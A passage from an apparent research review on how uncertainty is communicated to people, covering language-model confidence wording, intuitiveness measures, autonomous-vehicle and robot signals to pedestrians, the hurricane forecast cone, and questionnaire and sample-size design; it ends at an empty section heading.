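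Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well a model's answers convey its internal confidence to readers. They ran experiments with 301 people and three models that are now old: GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o. Participants read a model's answers to 40 questions and estimated the probability that each was correct, judging from the text without seeing the model's internal confidence.

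With the models' ordinary explanations, participants overestimated how often the answers were right. Steyvers and colleagues use the term "calibration gap" for the difference in calibration between the model's confidence and the reader's. They also found a discrimination gap, which concerns how well people can tell right answers from wrong ones. They measured discrimination as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1.

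| Model | Model's internal confidence | Readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' internal probabilities thus contained useful information about which answers were wrong, but very little of it reached the readers.

In a second set of experiments, the researchers had the models begin their answers with phrases such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Readers' estimates rose with each step, so they understood the order of the phrases. But estimates also rose with the length of the explanation, even though longer explanations did not help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. Readers apparently took length as a sign of confidence, as pedestrians may have done with smooth braking.

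Matching the phrase to the model's internal confidence narrowed both gaps. Steyvers and colleagues found this by selecting cases from their existing data in which the phrase happened to match, not by testing new participants. The improvement did not help people answer more multiple-choice questions correctly, because they rarely knew enough to correct the model. They chose the same answer as the model 82% of the time.

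The effect of such phrases may be weaker in ordinary use. In Warren and colleagues' much larger chatbot experiment, the confidence signal had only a tiny effect on ratings of accuracy. Steyvers and colleagues asked participants to judge a series of short answers, some of which contained only the answer and the phrase. That probably drew more attention to the wording than a normal conversation would.

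More recent research suggests that models' wording still often fails to match their accuracy. According to *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), most models express doubt in a poorly calibrated way unless they receive explicit instructions or extra training. Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that commercial models were still overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. Someone who reads "I'm sure" exactly as the model's developers intended will therefore tend to trust the model too much on hard questions.

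## Intuitiveness: is the signal understood without instruction or effort?

People sometimes have to puzzle over a signal before they read it correctly, and a pedestrian watching a car brake has little time for that. Researchers long avoided the word "intuitive" as too vague, so Naumann, Hurtienne and colleagues (2007) proposed a definition in *Intuitive Use of User Interfaces*. They call a system intuitively usable for a certain task when a particular user can interact with it effectively by applying previous knowledge without conscious thought.

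A display is intuitive only for a particular person doing a particular task. A percentage is intuitive for a phone owner deciding whether to charge the phone, but the same figure on the front of a car may not be intuitive when that person is deciding whether to cross the road.

The word "effectively" also rules out quick readings that are wrong. In the crossing experiment, some participants mistook the percentage for the car's battery level. They were applying previous knowledge, probably with little effort, but by this definition the display was still not intuitive for them because they misread it.

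### Where the knowledge comes from

Naumann and colleagues arranged previous knowledge in four levels. The lowest is innate and includes reflexes. The second is what children learn by moving around and handling things, such as how gravity and speed work. The third is cultural knowledge, such as which colour to wear to a funeral, and the highest is expertise gained in a job or hobby. More people share the knowledge at the lower levels, and they have used it more often, so they are more likely to apply it without thinking.

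The same researchers expected people under stress or heavy mental load to fall back on the lower levels. If so, a hurried pedestrian might do better with a signal based on movement than with a percentage, which people learn to read at school. In the crossing experiment, however, participants rated the percentage as more intuitive, although Luo and colleagues did not measure stress and tested only one style of uneven braking.

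### Familiarity, ease, liking and training

Familiarity can make a signal intuitive, but it can also mislead, as the battery readings show. People can feel that a signal is easy to understand even when they misread it.

People may also like a display that works poorly for them. *Decision making with visualizations* (Padilla, Creem-Regehr and colleagues, 2018) describes a study by Hegarty and colleagues in which both novices and professional meteorologists preferred realistic-looking maps, even though these slowed the novices down and drew their attention to irrelevant detail.

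Naumann and colleagues allow intuitive use to draw on knowledge from any source, as long as the person applies it unconsciously. A red light is therefore intuitive for an experienced driver, who had to learn what red means but now brakes without thinking. The standard is stricter for lay users, who by definition have had no instruction. If people read a signal effortlessly after a briefing, it may be clear and easy to use, but the briefing makes it impossible to tell whether it was intuitive beforehand.

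### How researchers measure it

The crossing experiment measured intuitiveness with a single rating, which may capture how effortless the signal felt to read but does not show whether participants read it correctly. They did not know whether they had understood it, so someone who instantly took "20%" for the battery level could honestly have given the top score.

Longer questionnaires divide intuitiveness into parts. The QUESI, whose English version appears in *Questionnaire*, has people rate their agreement with 14 statements, such as "I barely had to concentrate on using the system," on a five-point scale. The statements cover mental effort, achievement of goals, effort of learning, familiarity and errors. This comes closer to the full definition, but people still judge their own success. At the crossing, every car stopped, so participants could have agreed that they had achieved their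 goal even if they misunderstood the percentage.

The 17 items in the INTUI questionnaire, by Diefenbach and Ullrich, cover effortlessness, gut feeling, how "magical" the interaction felt and how easily people can put into words what they did. People often cannot explain a judgement they made without conscious thought, so interviews could understate how well they read a motion signal. For example, a pedestrian who sensed a car's hesitation and waited might struggle to explain why afterwards.

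Response time is an objective but imperfect measure of effort. Naumann and colleagues point out that an action can take a long time but need very little thought. Uneven braking, for example, takes several seconds to unfold, even if the person understands it immediately.

Researchers can measure effort more directly by giving people a second task, such as remembering a string of digits, while they read the signal. If reading the signal is nearly automatic, the second task should interfere little with it. Researchers can also compare people with more and less working memory, the limited amount of information a person can hold and use at once. Padilla and colleagues describe an experiment by Lohse in which people used profit charts to allocate budgets. Working memory made no difference when the charts covered three regions, but people with more of it did better when the charts covered nine.

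The best test of correctness is first-trial accuracy, the share of people who interpret a signal correctly the first time they see it, with no explanation. Each person can provide only one such result, so the test needs many participants. To estimate a share near 50% to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, researchers need about

n = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.10² ≈ 96 people

for each signal, or 384 for the four in the crossing experiment. First-trial accuracy says nothing about effort, so it works best alongside a second task or a time limit.

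### Rating symbols and reading maps

*Visual Semiotics & Uncertainty Visualization* (MacEachren, Roth and colleagues, 2012) compared intuitiveness ratings with performance. In the first experiment, 72 people rated 76 sets of three symbols from 1 (illogical) to 7 (logical). The symbols in each set stood for different levels of certainty. Sets that varied a single visual feature, such as size or blur, appeared in two versions with opposite meanings. For size, the larger symbol meant more certainty in one version and less in the other.

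| Visual feature | Appearance that people accepted as less certain | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Blur | More blurred | Above 5 |
| Position | Further from the centre | Above 5 |
| Lightness | Lighter | Above 5 |
| Arrangement | Less orderly | 4 to 5 |
| Size | Smaller | 4 to 5 |
| Transparency | More obscured | 4 to 5 |
| Saturation, hue, orientation, shape | None | Below 4 |

The low rating for saturation (how vivid a colour is) surprised the researchers, because earlier writers had often recommended it as an intuitive sign of uncertainty. Designers' intuitions are evidently less reliable than testing.

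Other sets represented particular kinds of uncertainty, such as doubt about where something was or when it happened. For these, the researchers compared abstract symbols with pictorial ones, such as targets, clocks and smiley faces. Participants rated the pictorial symbols slightly higher on average (5.13 against 4.98) but took longer to rate them. People can see at a glance which of three dots is the largest, but a picture has to remind them of the right idea.

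These ratings have two important limits. All the participants studied or worked with maps, so they were not lay users. The screen also labelled the certain and uncertain ends of each set. Participants therefore judged how well a symbol suited a meaning they already knew, which is easier than working out the meaning from the symbol.

The second experiment tested performance. Thirty people, again with some knowledge of maps, compared two regions of nine symbols each and clicked on the one they judged less certain overall. In an easy trial, seven of the nine symbols in one region might show the highest uncertainty, while seven in the other showed the lowest. Each person completed 240 trials and saw a legend before each one. The trials used 20 symbol sets, most of them the highest-rated from the first experiment.

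Ratings and performance partly agreed. Blur and lightness had both scored well, and people read them equally quickly and accurately. Pictorial symbols had taken longer to rate than abstract ones, and they also took longer to read, at 3.8 seconds per comparison against 3.1. But although pictorial symbols were rated slightly higher, people did not read them more accurately overall.

Ratings and performance differed most clearly for symbols showing the accuracy of a location. Participants in the first experiment rated the pictorial symbols as more intuitive, but those in the second were faster and more accurate with dots of different sizes. This may be partly because the second experiment left out one poorly rated abstract set. For the precision of a time, the ratings showed no clear difference between pictorial and abstract symbols, but people read pictures of timepieces faster and more accurately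 than a scale with tick marks. For the trustworthiness of a location, people read the pictorial symbols more accurately but more slowly than the abstract ones.

In the second experiment, MacEachren and colleagues tested mainly the highest-rated designs, so they could not show whether low ratings predict poor performance. Hue and saturation might have worked well with a legend. The ratings are a reasonable way to discard designs that seem illogical, but less useful for choosing between good ones.

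### Colour in automated driving

Hue did badly in these ratings, yet drivers in the augmented-reality study by Kunze and colleagues ranked a blue-to-red color range first for showing urgency. The two results are compatible if people associate red with danger more readily than with doubt. Pedestrians who see a red signal might then wait without understanding that the car is uncertain.

Colley, Speidel and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Uncertain Trajectory Prediction Visualization in Highly Automated Vehicles*, tested colour from a passenger's point of view. In their first online experiment, 280 people each watched a two-minute video of a simulated ride. Most of the videos showed each vehicle's predicted path as a line, a double line or a cone on the road. The path either stayed white or changed from blue to red as the prediction became less certain, and it either faded out or stayed solid.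 One group saw no paths.

The detailed results in Colley and colleagues' paper do not firmly support the claim in its summary that colour conveys uncertainty best. No design was clearly best, and none differed significantly from the video without paths in trust, perceived safety or mental workload. Fading slightly reduced people's ratings of how well they understood what was happening. The researchers chose a coloured line for their second experiment partly because earlier studies had used one.

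In that experiment, 238 people watched a real drive of nearly seven minutes. Seeing the car's own planned path raised their trust from 3.41 to 3.71 on a five-point scale. Every path used the same colours, so the result cannot show whether colour helped. One participant said the colours made them doubt whether the car could drive at all.

Neither experiment tested intuitiveness, because the instructions explained that blue meant high certainty and red meant low. But the experiments show how a setting can change the meaning of a visual feature. Colley and colleagues decided against blur, one of the highest-rated features in the map study, because passengers might blame the display technology. One participant also said the transparent double lines could easily be mistaken for headlights.

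### Fast and effortful processing

Padilla and colleagues distinguish between two types of thinking to explain why a display can be easy to read and still mislead. Type 1 is fast and uses little working memory, while Type 2 is slower and requires deliberate effort. The two often work together, and either can produce a right or wrong answer.

Suppose a chart has two bars, with values of 2.4 and 1.9, and a viewer has to say whether their average is closer to 2 or 2.2. At a glance, the midpoint seems to be near the prominent tick mark at 2. The average is actually (2.4 + 1.9) / 2 = 2.15, which is closer to 2.2. The quick answer is wrong, but the viewer has no particular reason to doubt it.

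A display takes more effort to read when it conflicts with what people expect. If a graph puts higher values lower on the page, viewers have to mentally flip it, which takes time and working memory. Someone in a hurry may skip this step, read the graph the usual way and get it backwards. With an intuitive signal, the quick reading is also the correct one.

Boundaries often cause quick mistakes. People tend to treat everything inside an outline as alike and everything outside it as different, even when the underlying probability changes gradually. Padilla and colleagues give the example of the circle that a phone map draws around a user's estimated position. People were more likely to think in terms of inside and outside when the circle had a hard edge than when it faded out.

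### The hurricane cone

The "cone of uncertainty" is a familiar example of a display that people find easy to read but misinterpret. The US National Hurricane Center draws it on maps to show the probable path of a storm's centre. The cone widens because forecasts are less accurate further ahead, and forecasters base its width on their errors over the previous five years.

Many people misread the cone on a storm forecast map. Some think its widening shape means that the storm will grow. According to the Miami Herald, a University of Miami study found that most Floridians surveyed took the shaded area to be the places that the storm would affect. A storm can do damage far from its centre and outside the cone. Both mistakes are understandable, because a larger shape usually means a larger thing and a shaded area on a map usually marks where something is.

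The second mistake becomes more dangerous as forecasts improve. The Miami Herald reported that the three-day section of the cone had shrunk from 172 miles to 92 in about a decade. A person who thinks the cone marks the danger zone might conclude that storms now threaten a smaller area, when only the forecasts have changed.

Redesigning the display can replace one misreading with another. In *Effects of ensemble and summary displays on interpretations of geospatial uncertainty data*, Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr (2017) compared the hurricane forecast cone with a set of lines that each showed a possible path. People judged the probabilities better with the lines, which had no outline to suggest a growing storm. But if a line happened to pass through a place, they expected more damage there than at a place closer to the storm's most likely path.

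The National Hurricane Center (2026) has adopted a version of the map that keeps the cone and adds inland storm watches and warnings. A summary of research at Florida State University (FSU, 2026) reports that the new map helps people identify the areas under a watch but does not change how they perceive their risk. Adding correct information evidently does not guarantee people will revise their first impression.

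An intuitiveness rating could easily miss this kind of failure, because people who misread the cone don't find it difficult to read. Similarly, a pedestrian who sees a car display a green crossing may feel that its meaning is obvious, even if the car has no information about traffic in the next lane and is signalling only that it has stopped.

### Hesitation as a cue

Hesitant movement seems a promising way to show uncertainty without instruction, because people see it in each other from childhood. When two people reach for the same object, for example, one may stop short or draw back. According to *Dance2Hesitate*, Moon and colleagues recorded such moments, identified a typical pattern of acceleration and used it to program a robot arm.

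However, the knowledge does not transfer easily to every machine. *Dance2Hesitate* notes that people find humanlike robots easier to interpret than arms or vehicles, and that a pause can look like caution in one setting and a malfunction in another. Luo and colleagues cite a finding by Schmidt and colleagues that pedestrians often see unexpected vehicle movements as erratic or even hostile.

At the crossing, seven participants read the uneven braking as hesitation. Others thought the car was confused or changing its mind, which is close enough that up to 12 of the 15 interpretations might be counted as correct. The other three blamed a system error. A system error would also be a reason to wait, so this mistake matters less when the car really is unsure than when it is confident and the pedestrian waits for no reason.

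Experiments reported in *Anatomy of Uncertainty* help explain which movements look hesitant. The researchers animated a robot arm reaching towards an object and measured its progress as

ρ = −(rate of change of the distance to the goal).

The arm is getting closer when ρ is positive, staying at the same distance when ρ is zero, and drawing back when ρ is negative. A confident arm never draws back, while a hesitant arm advances, pauses and retreats, so its ρ repeatedly changes sign.

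Fifty-five people watched videos of four movements, with no time limit. The hesitant movement had five pauses, three slow retreats of 5 centimetres each and a gentle approach. From a list of options, 34 people (62%) chose "hesitant" for it, well above chance, and 14 chose "fearful". But participants saw all four movements together, so they could work out some answers by elimination. Before they saw the list, they most often described the hesitant movement as "confused". Two pedestrians at the crossing also thought the car was confused.

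Participants then compared pairs of hesitant movements that differed in one respect. The table shows which changes made the arm look more hesitant and whether the low-confidence car in the crossing experiment had the same feature.

| Change to the robot arm | People who found it more hesitant, and less | Low-confidence car |
|---|---|---|
| More retreats | 54 and 1 | Never moved backwards |
| Longer retreats | 42 and 8 | Never moved backwards |
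| Longer pauses | 36 and 5 | Did not pause before its final stop |
| Gentler acceleration towards the goal | 37 and 5 | Sped up more abruptly than the confident car |

The car showed none of these cues, and it accelerated abruptly, which is the opposite of what made the arm look hesitant. This may be why participants found the low-confidence motion less intuitive than the high-confidence motion. The comparison is only suggestive, because an arm reaching for an object has a different goal from a car approaching a crossing, and *Anatomy of Uncertainty* did not test vehicles.

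A car could pause by stopping early and then creeping forward, but it cannot safely back away in traffic, so the most effective cue is largely unavailable to it. The crossing experiment showed that one imitation of hesitation worked poorly, but not whether a slower, gentler one would work better.

People also read hesitation more reliably when they know what it is about. In the pill-sorting study by Schömbs and colleagues, raters who knew that the robot's movement expressed confidence identified low confidence almost every time. Pedestrians had to work out for themselves both what the signal was about and what it meant.

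### Whether instruction makes intuitiveness unnecessary

One objection is that intuitiveness matters only at first. Traffic lights work even though people have to learn what they mean. A city could explain a new signal through schools, driving tests and advertisements, and people might also learn it through repeated encounters. Luo and colleagues mention that Faas and colleagues suggested teaching pedestrians to recognise a malfunction from a car's external display.

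Research on weather maps supports part of this argument. Padilla and colleagues describe an experiment in which Hegarty and colleagues asked people to judge from a map's lines of equal air pressure whether an arrow showed the correct wind direction. Making the lines more prominent drew people's eyes to them but did not improve their answers until they had learned how to use them. After the lesson, they did better with the map that emphasised the pressure lines.

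Explanations have also helped in other experiments. People who had read about the uncertainty markings on the landing-site maps could act on them within 25 seconds, and drivers who had learned what Kunze's light strip meant responded to it quickly. But these participants had just received an explanation and knew they would need it, while a pedestrian might have seen an advertisement about the signal months earlier. If a campaign reached 80% of people and 80% of those remembered it correctly, only 64% of pedestrians would know what the signal meant. The rest, including many visitors and young children, would have to rely on intuition.

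Some misreadings also persist after instruction. Padilla and colleagues argue that biases caused by a display's visual form can be very hard to override, even with effort. The hurricane cone has appeared on forecasts since 2002, and many Floridians see it every year. Both versions of the map that FSU describes carry a banner warning that hazardous conditions can occur outside the cone.

Time pressure may make such habits harder to suppress. In the colour-map experiments, people with a short deadline made more errors when the legend went against their expectations. A pedestrian who has learned that a car's sudden acceleration means "unsure" might fall back on a more obvious interpretation when the car is only seconds away.

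Instruction is most promising for signals that mean nothing to people at first, such as an unfamiliar symbol or a cyan lamp. It helps less with a signal that already suggests something else, because people have to suppress the old meaning each time they see it. For a percentage displayed in a car, adding the word "sure" might do more good than teaching drivers that the number is not the battery level.

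## How the three criteria depend on one another

Visibility, clarity and intuitiveness can most simply be seen as a chain. A pedestrian has to notice a signal, read it correctly and finish reading it soon enough to act. Conzola and Wogalter (2001) describe warnings similarly in *A Communication--Human Information Processing (C--HIP) approach to warning effectiveness in the workplace*. They follow a warning through attention, comprehension, beliefs and attitudes, motivation and compliance, and argue that a bottleneck at any stage can stop the process. The three criteria cover only attention and comprehension.

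### Multiplying the steps

The chance that a signal gets through is a product of probabilities:

P(success) = P(notices) × P(reads correctly, if they notice) × P(reads in time, if they notice and read correctly)

Each probability after the first applies only to people who have passed the earlier steps. The table compares two imaginary displays.

| | Notice | Read correctly | Read in time | Average | Product |
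|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display A | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.428 |
| Display B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.432 |

Display A has the higher average across the three criteria, but B succeeds slightly more often. Of 1,000 pedestrians, 950 notice A, 475 read it correctly and about 428 do so in time. For B, the numbers are 600, 480 and 432. The difference of four people hardly matters, but the displays need different improvements. If everyone noticed A, only 450 would read it correctly in time, whereas wording as clear as B's would raise that number to 684. B would also reach 684 if it were as noticeable as A.

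The product counts all failures equally, although some may be more dangerous than others. When A fails, it is mostly because people have misread the display, and they may act on the mistake, whereas when B fails, it is mostly because people never noticed the display and have to judge the car by its movement, as they would have without a display.

Researchers also have to measure each probability among the users it applies to. Suppose they test B's clarity by pointing everyone to the screen. The 60% of users who would have noticed it anyway read it correctly 80% of the time, but the other 40% of users read it correctly only 40% of the time. The test gives a clarity of 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.64, and multiplying that by the other two probabilities gives a success rate of 0.35 instead of 0.43.

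### Signals that fail at one step

Chen, Cohen and colleagues (2020), in *Autonomous Vehicle Visual Signals for Pedestrians*, tested lights on a self-driving car at the University of Waterloo. The lights showed what the car was doing or about to do, not how sure it was. To measure visibility, they had 28 people look straight ahead while the car approached at 5 km/h and say "stop" when they spotted the car or its light out of the corner of an eye. In a second test, 17 people from the same group looked at the lights and pressed Stop or Go on a phone as quickly as they could, first without explanation and then after two minutes of training. Three of the lights failed in different ways.

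A solid turquoise light was clear and intuitive but hard to notice. Without training, most people took its calm colour to mean they could cross, which suited a car stopping or at rest. But in the visibility test, they spotted it at an average of 5.8 metres, compared with about 8 metres for lights that blinked or moved. At 5 km/h, 5.8 metres gives about four seconds' warning, but at 30 km/h it would give only 0.7 seconds. The difference between solid and moving lights was significant only under overcast skies. In daylight, people generally saw the car before they saw any light.

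A "chase" light, which spread outwards four times a second, was easy to notice and quick to read, but people misread it. Untrained participants responded to it in 2.3 seconds, faster than to any other light, and most pressed Stop. Training that gave it the opposite meaning did not change their minds. They associated fast movement with danger and would not risk crossing.

A solid amber light was noticeable and could be clear with training, but it was not intuitive. Untrained participants were divided over whether it described the car or told them what to do. After training, most correctly pressed Stop, and their response time fell from 2.7 to 2.3 seconds. People could also notice the light at close range. On a test track, participants signalled when they were willing to cross. They stopped signalling about four seconds earlier when a stationary car turned on the amber light before moving off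 than when it gave no signal.

Chen and colleagues also drove the car past a campus crossing with its driver hidden behind tinted glass. Eight pedestrians answered questions after meeting the car with its lights in use, and four of them remembered the lights. All four assumed the lights showed the car's intentions, but none knew how to interpret them. On these figures, the success rate is 0.5 × 0 = 0, however quickly people looked at the lights. But with a sample of only four, the true share of people who understand the lights, among those who remember them, could be as high as 60% (95% confidence interval).

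### Objections to the chain

The multiplication follows from the rules of probability, but the chain also depends on two assumptions that could be wrong. One is that a signal helps only people who notice it. The other is that designers can improve one step without changing the others.

Movement may influence people who do not report noticing it. *See What I Mean?* (Ebisu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a study of robot displays, cites earlier research in which a robot's nonverbal cues helped people even when they did not report them.

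However, people who say they noticed nothing have sometimes seen more than they admit. Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, briefly showed people a cross and asked which of its arms was longer. On the fourth trial, a red line appeared as well. Afterwards, 28.6% of participants said they had noticed nothing unusual, but 63.6% of these people correctly said which side the line had been on, when guessing would give 50%. If k is the share who had picked up the line's position and the rest guessed, then

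k + (1 − k) / 2 = 0.636, so k ≈ 0.27.

About a quarter of the people who denied noticing the line would therefore have perceived where it was. In another experiment, Nartker and colleagues found that people were cautious about answering "yes". Only 7% did so when nothing extra had appeared, compared with 71% when something had. So some apparent effects of unnoticed movement may come from movement that people noticed but did not report.

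To separate these explanations, researchers could randomly show pedestrians smooth or uneven braking, ask whether they noticed anything unusual, and then make them choose which kind they had seen. If those who answered "no" chose no better than chance but still waited longer in front of the unevenly braking car, the movement would have influenced them without their noticing it, and the chain would be incomplete. If they chose better than chance, the first question had probably undercounted the people who noticed. Even if uneven braking did make people wait longer, that would not show that they had understood the car's uncertainty, since people may wait simply because a car speeds up.

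Clarity may also affect visibility, because people may notice a signal sooner if they understand it. A pedestrian who knows what a turquoise light means has a reason to look for one. Researchers could test this by showing all participants an unfamiliar light equally often but explaining its meaning to only half of them. If the informed group then spotted the light from further away, clarity would be improving visibility. If both groups spotted it at about the same distance, designers could treat the two criteria separately.

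Visibility also affects whether people finish reading the signal in time. Untrained participants took 2.3 seconds to respond to the chase light, so a pedestrian with 4.9 seconds before the car stops would have to notice it within 2.6 seconds. For a slowly expanding light, which took participants 3.2 seconds, the limit is 1.7 seconds. A brighter light could therefore help people respond in time without being any more intuitive. Eye tracking could separate the two effects. If brightness makes people look sooner but does not change the time from their first look to their answer, it has improved only visibility.

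The amber light shows that a signal can be clear and quick to read without being intuitive. After training, people read it correctly and quickly, but only because they had just learned what it meant. Intuitiveness is harder to separate from clarity and speed for people without training. Two signals that are equally accurate and fast for them might differ only in the effort each takes. Researchers could test this by having people count cars in the far lane while they read each signal. If one signal interfered more with the counting, intuitiveness would measure something that clarity and speed do not. If signals that matched on accuracy and speed always interfered equally, a separate criterion would add little for lay users.

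### What ratings leave unresolved

In the crossing experiment, Luo and colleagues measured each criterion with one question, asked once after each crossing. A question's reliability is the share of variation in its answers that reflects real differences rather than random noise. Researchers usually estimate it by asking several questions about the same thing or by repeating a question under the same conditions. Luo and colleagues collected only one answer per person and condition, so neither method can be used on their data.

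Unreliable questions can make two closely related criteria look distinct. The correlation that researchers observe is roughly

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of question 1 × reliability of question 2).

If clarity and intuitiveness truly correlate at 0.8 but each question has a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation will be only 0.4.

A general liking for a signal strengthens the correlations between ratings, because someone who enjoys a display may score it highly on everything, including qualities they have hardly thought about. Suppose each rating is the sum of the quality being rated, general liking and random noise, and all three vary independently and equally. Any two ratings will then correlate at about 0.33, even if the qualities are unrelated.

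Participants' liking for the percentage display could explain why it scored higher than the uneven braking on all six ratings in the crossing experiment. Liking does not easily explain why high confidence raised the user experience rating but had no significant effect on visibility, or why only intuitiveness showed a significant interaction. Participants therefore seem to have distinguished between the questions to some extent. The evidence is limited because a significant effect on one rating and a non-significant effect on another do not show that the two effects differ.

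### Whether ratings match performance

*How to Assess Visual Communication of Uncertainty?* (Kinkeldey, MacEachren and Schiewe, 2014) reviewed 44 studies of how people read uncertainty on maps and similar displays. Some tasks in these studies had right answers, such as reading a value, comparing two areas or finding the most uncertain place. In others, participants gave opinions, such as how confident they were in their answers or which display they preferred.

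In most studies that measured confidence, people were more confident with displays that they read more accurately or quickly. Preference was a less reliable guide to performance. In one set of experiments, people preferred dashed lines for showing uncertainty, although they could distinguish only three levels with them, compared with up to four for blurred or grey lines. In another study, people liked colour saturation but did not read it well. Exceptions include a study in which most participants preferred separate maps for data and uncertainty and also read uncertainty most accurately from them. Confidence may match performance more closely partly because it concerns an answer a person has just given, whereas preference can also depend on taste and habit.

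The review covers visibility and intuitiveness in much less depth. Kinkeldey and colleagues found only a few studies that assessed intuitiveness, and none of the tasks they describe tests whether people notice an uncertainty display without being told to look for it. They also warn that comparisons between the studies are only a starting point because the methods varied so much.

More recent research has measured performance and opinions together. Karagappa, Kaur Betz and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Communication in Time Series Predictions*, showed 94 people five kinds of line chart with uncertain forecasts. For each kind, participants used a slider to make three estimates of the probability that a value would fall within a certain range. They also rated on five-point scales how hard the task was, how well they had done, how cluttered the chart looked and how attractive it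 was. The researchers added up each person's three errors to get a total, E, and converted it into a score:

performance = (largest E − E) / (largest E − smallest E)

If totals ranged from 20 to 120 points, someone with a total of 45 would score 0.75. The score ranks people against each other, so even a 1 does not mean the person estimated the probabilities correctly.

Participants who found a chart cluttered also tended to find it unattractive and to think they had done badly. These correlations were strong by the researchers' scale (0.40 to 0.69). Participants' overall liking for a chart may have influenced all three ratings, or clutter may have made the chart both ugly and hard to read. Karagappa and colleagues concluded that clutter and unattractive design were also associated with worse performance, so the ratings may have contained some useful information.

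The match was weaker in a second study of 31 people from health authorities, medicine and neuroscience. Perceived success still correlated with difficulty, but no longer with clutter. Participants had the highest median performance with a chart that showed uncertainty as circles of different sizes, although its lead over a blurred chart fell just short of significance (p = .058). The researchers found nothing in the ratings to explain this lead. In about a third of cases, participants said they did not have enough information to make the estimate, which a rating of clutter or attractiveness would not reveal.

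Ebisu and colleagues found a clearer mismatch. They recruited 37 passers-by in a university atrium to guide a small robot through a maze. The robot could detect walls the person could not see, and the person could see fires the robot could not detect. After each move, the robot's screen suggested the next one with either a pair of eyes or an icon such as an arrow. If the person did not respond within four seconds, the robot moved by itself. One group saw animated eyes and icons, and the other saw still ones.

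Participants then rated how well they understood the robot and explained in their own words what each signal meant. Three people graded these explanations from 0 (wrong) to 2 (completely right), leaving out signals that participants did not remember seeing. The grades therefore measure clarity only among people who remembered seeing a signal, much like the middle probability in the chain.

| Display | Mazes completed | Tested understanding (0 to 2) | Correlation between rated and tested understanding |
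|---|---|---|---|
| Still eyes | 71% | 0.84 | 0.49 |
| Animated eyes | 68% | 0.89 | 0.28 |
| Still icons | 56% | 1.40 | 0.24 |
| Animated icons | 50% | 1.32 | 0.16 |

People understood the icons much better than the eyes, and animation made little difference to understanding. However, the group with animated displays gave higher ratings for trust (7.9 against 6.1) and satisfaction (8.3 against 6.9) on 11-point scales. A designer who relied on those ratings would have concentrated on animation, although replacing the eyes with icons would have done more for clarity.

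However, people completed more mazes with the eyes than with the arrows. Clear arrows may have made it easier to follow the robot's advice into a fire the robot could not detect. The difference may also be due to chance, because there were only about 18 attempts with each display.

None of the correlations between rated and tested understanding was statistically significant, and Ebisu and colleagues sensibly concluded that researchers should measure both. But the study does not show that the two are unrelated. The published p-values imply that only about 14 people saw the still displays. In a group that small, a correlation has to reach about 0.53 to be significant, and the 0.49 found for still eyes is compatible with a true value between roughly zero and 0.8. An unreliable self-rating would also have lowered the correlation.

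### An experiment that could separate them

Chen and colleagues came close to a suitable design by using separate tasks, but their lights differed in colour, movement and speed at the same time. It is therefore hard to tell which feature made a light noticeable and which gave it its meaning. A better experiment would change one feature for each criterion and test every combination:

| Change to a car's screen | What should change | What should stay the same |
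|---|---|---|
| Bright or dim text | How many people notice it | How many of those who notice it read it correctly |
| "Stopping: 20% sure" or "20% sure" with the car's fleet name | How many know what the figure is about | How many notice it |
| "20% sure" or "80% unsure" | How much effort it takes to read | How many read it correctly with unlimited time |

The fleet name keeps the versions similar in length, so that people do not notice one more often because it is longer. "80% unsure" gives the same information as "20% sure" but probably takes more thought, because people have to convert the first to the second.

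Each criterion would then have its own task. One group would cross a virtual street without being told about the screen and afterwards say what they had seen on the car. The screen would be blank for some of them, to measure false alarms. A second group would look at the screen with no time limit and explain what the figure referred to and how much certainty it indicated. A third group would read it under a time limit while remembering a string of digits. The researchers would also ask the first group what the message meant, to check whether people who notice a signal unprompted understand it better or worse than people told to look.

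Participants would finish by rating visibility, clarity and intuitiveness, answering several questions on each so that the researchers could estimate reliability. If brighter text raised only the visibility rating, participants would be judging the criteria separately. If it also raised the other two ratings but did not improve performance on the tasks for those criteria, a likely explanation would be that participants liked the display overall.

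This experiment would need far more than 26 people. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in correct readings from 50% to 65%, the researchers would need about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.65 × 0.35) / 0.15² ≈ 166 people

for each wording, or about 330 in the second group. Because every combination of features appears equally often, the same 330 people could also be used to compare bright with dim text. In the first group, only people who notice the screen can say what it means. If 60% notice it, the same comparison would take about 550 people, plus those who see a blank screen.

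## What user experience, trust and safety ratings add

A pedestrian may notice an uncertainty signal and read it correctly without effort, yet find it alarming or pointless. Visibility, clarity and intuitiveness do not cover this reaction, so researchers also ask people to rate their user experience, their trust in the system and how safe they felt. These ratings can help show whether people will accept a signal, but they are a poor guide to its accuracy, since people may rate a system more highly just because its output seems certain.

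### What the User Experience Questionnaire measures

The UEQ, which Luo and colleagues used in the crossing experiment, consists of 26 pairs of opposite words, such as "confusing" and "clear". For each pair, people mark one of seven points between the two words. Researchers convert each answer to a score from −3 (most negative) to +3 (most positive) and average the scores for pairs that belong to the same scale. For example, answers of +2, +1, +3 and +2 to the four perspicuity pairs give a perspicuity score of 2.

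Laugwitz, Held and Schrepp published the User Experience Questionnaire in 2008. They had people rate products such as business software on a larger set of word pairs, then looked for pairs whose ratings rose and fell together. Its handbook describes later checks in 11 usability tests with 144 participants and an online survey of 722 people. Answers within each scale were consistent enough to average. These checks do not show that the questionnaire suits a message on a passing car, which a pedestrian sees for a few seconds and does not operate.

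A shorter form, introduced in *Design and Evaluation of a Short Version of the User Experience Questionnaire*, has eight pairs. Four cover pragmatic quality, or how well a product supports a task, and four cover hedonic quality, or how interesting and original it is.

The modular UEQ+ lets researchers choose scales from a longer list. Participants also rate how important each scale is to them, and researchers can use these ratings as weights:

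overall score = Σ (importance × scale score) / Σ importance

### How the scales relate to the three criteria

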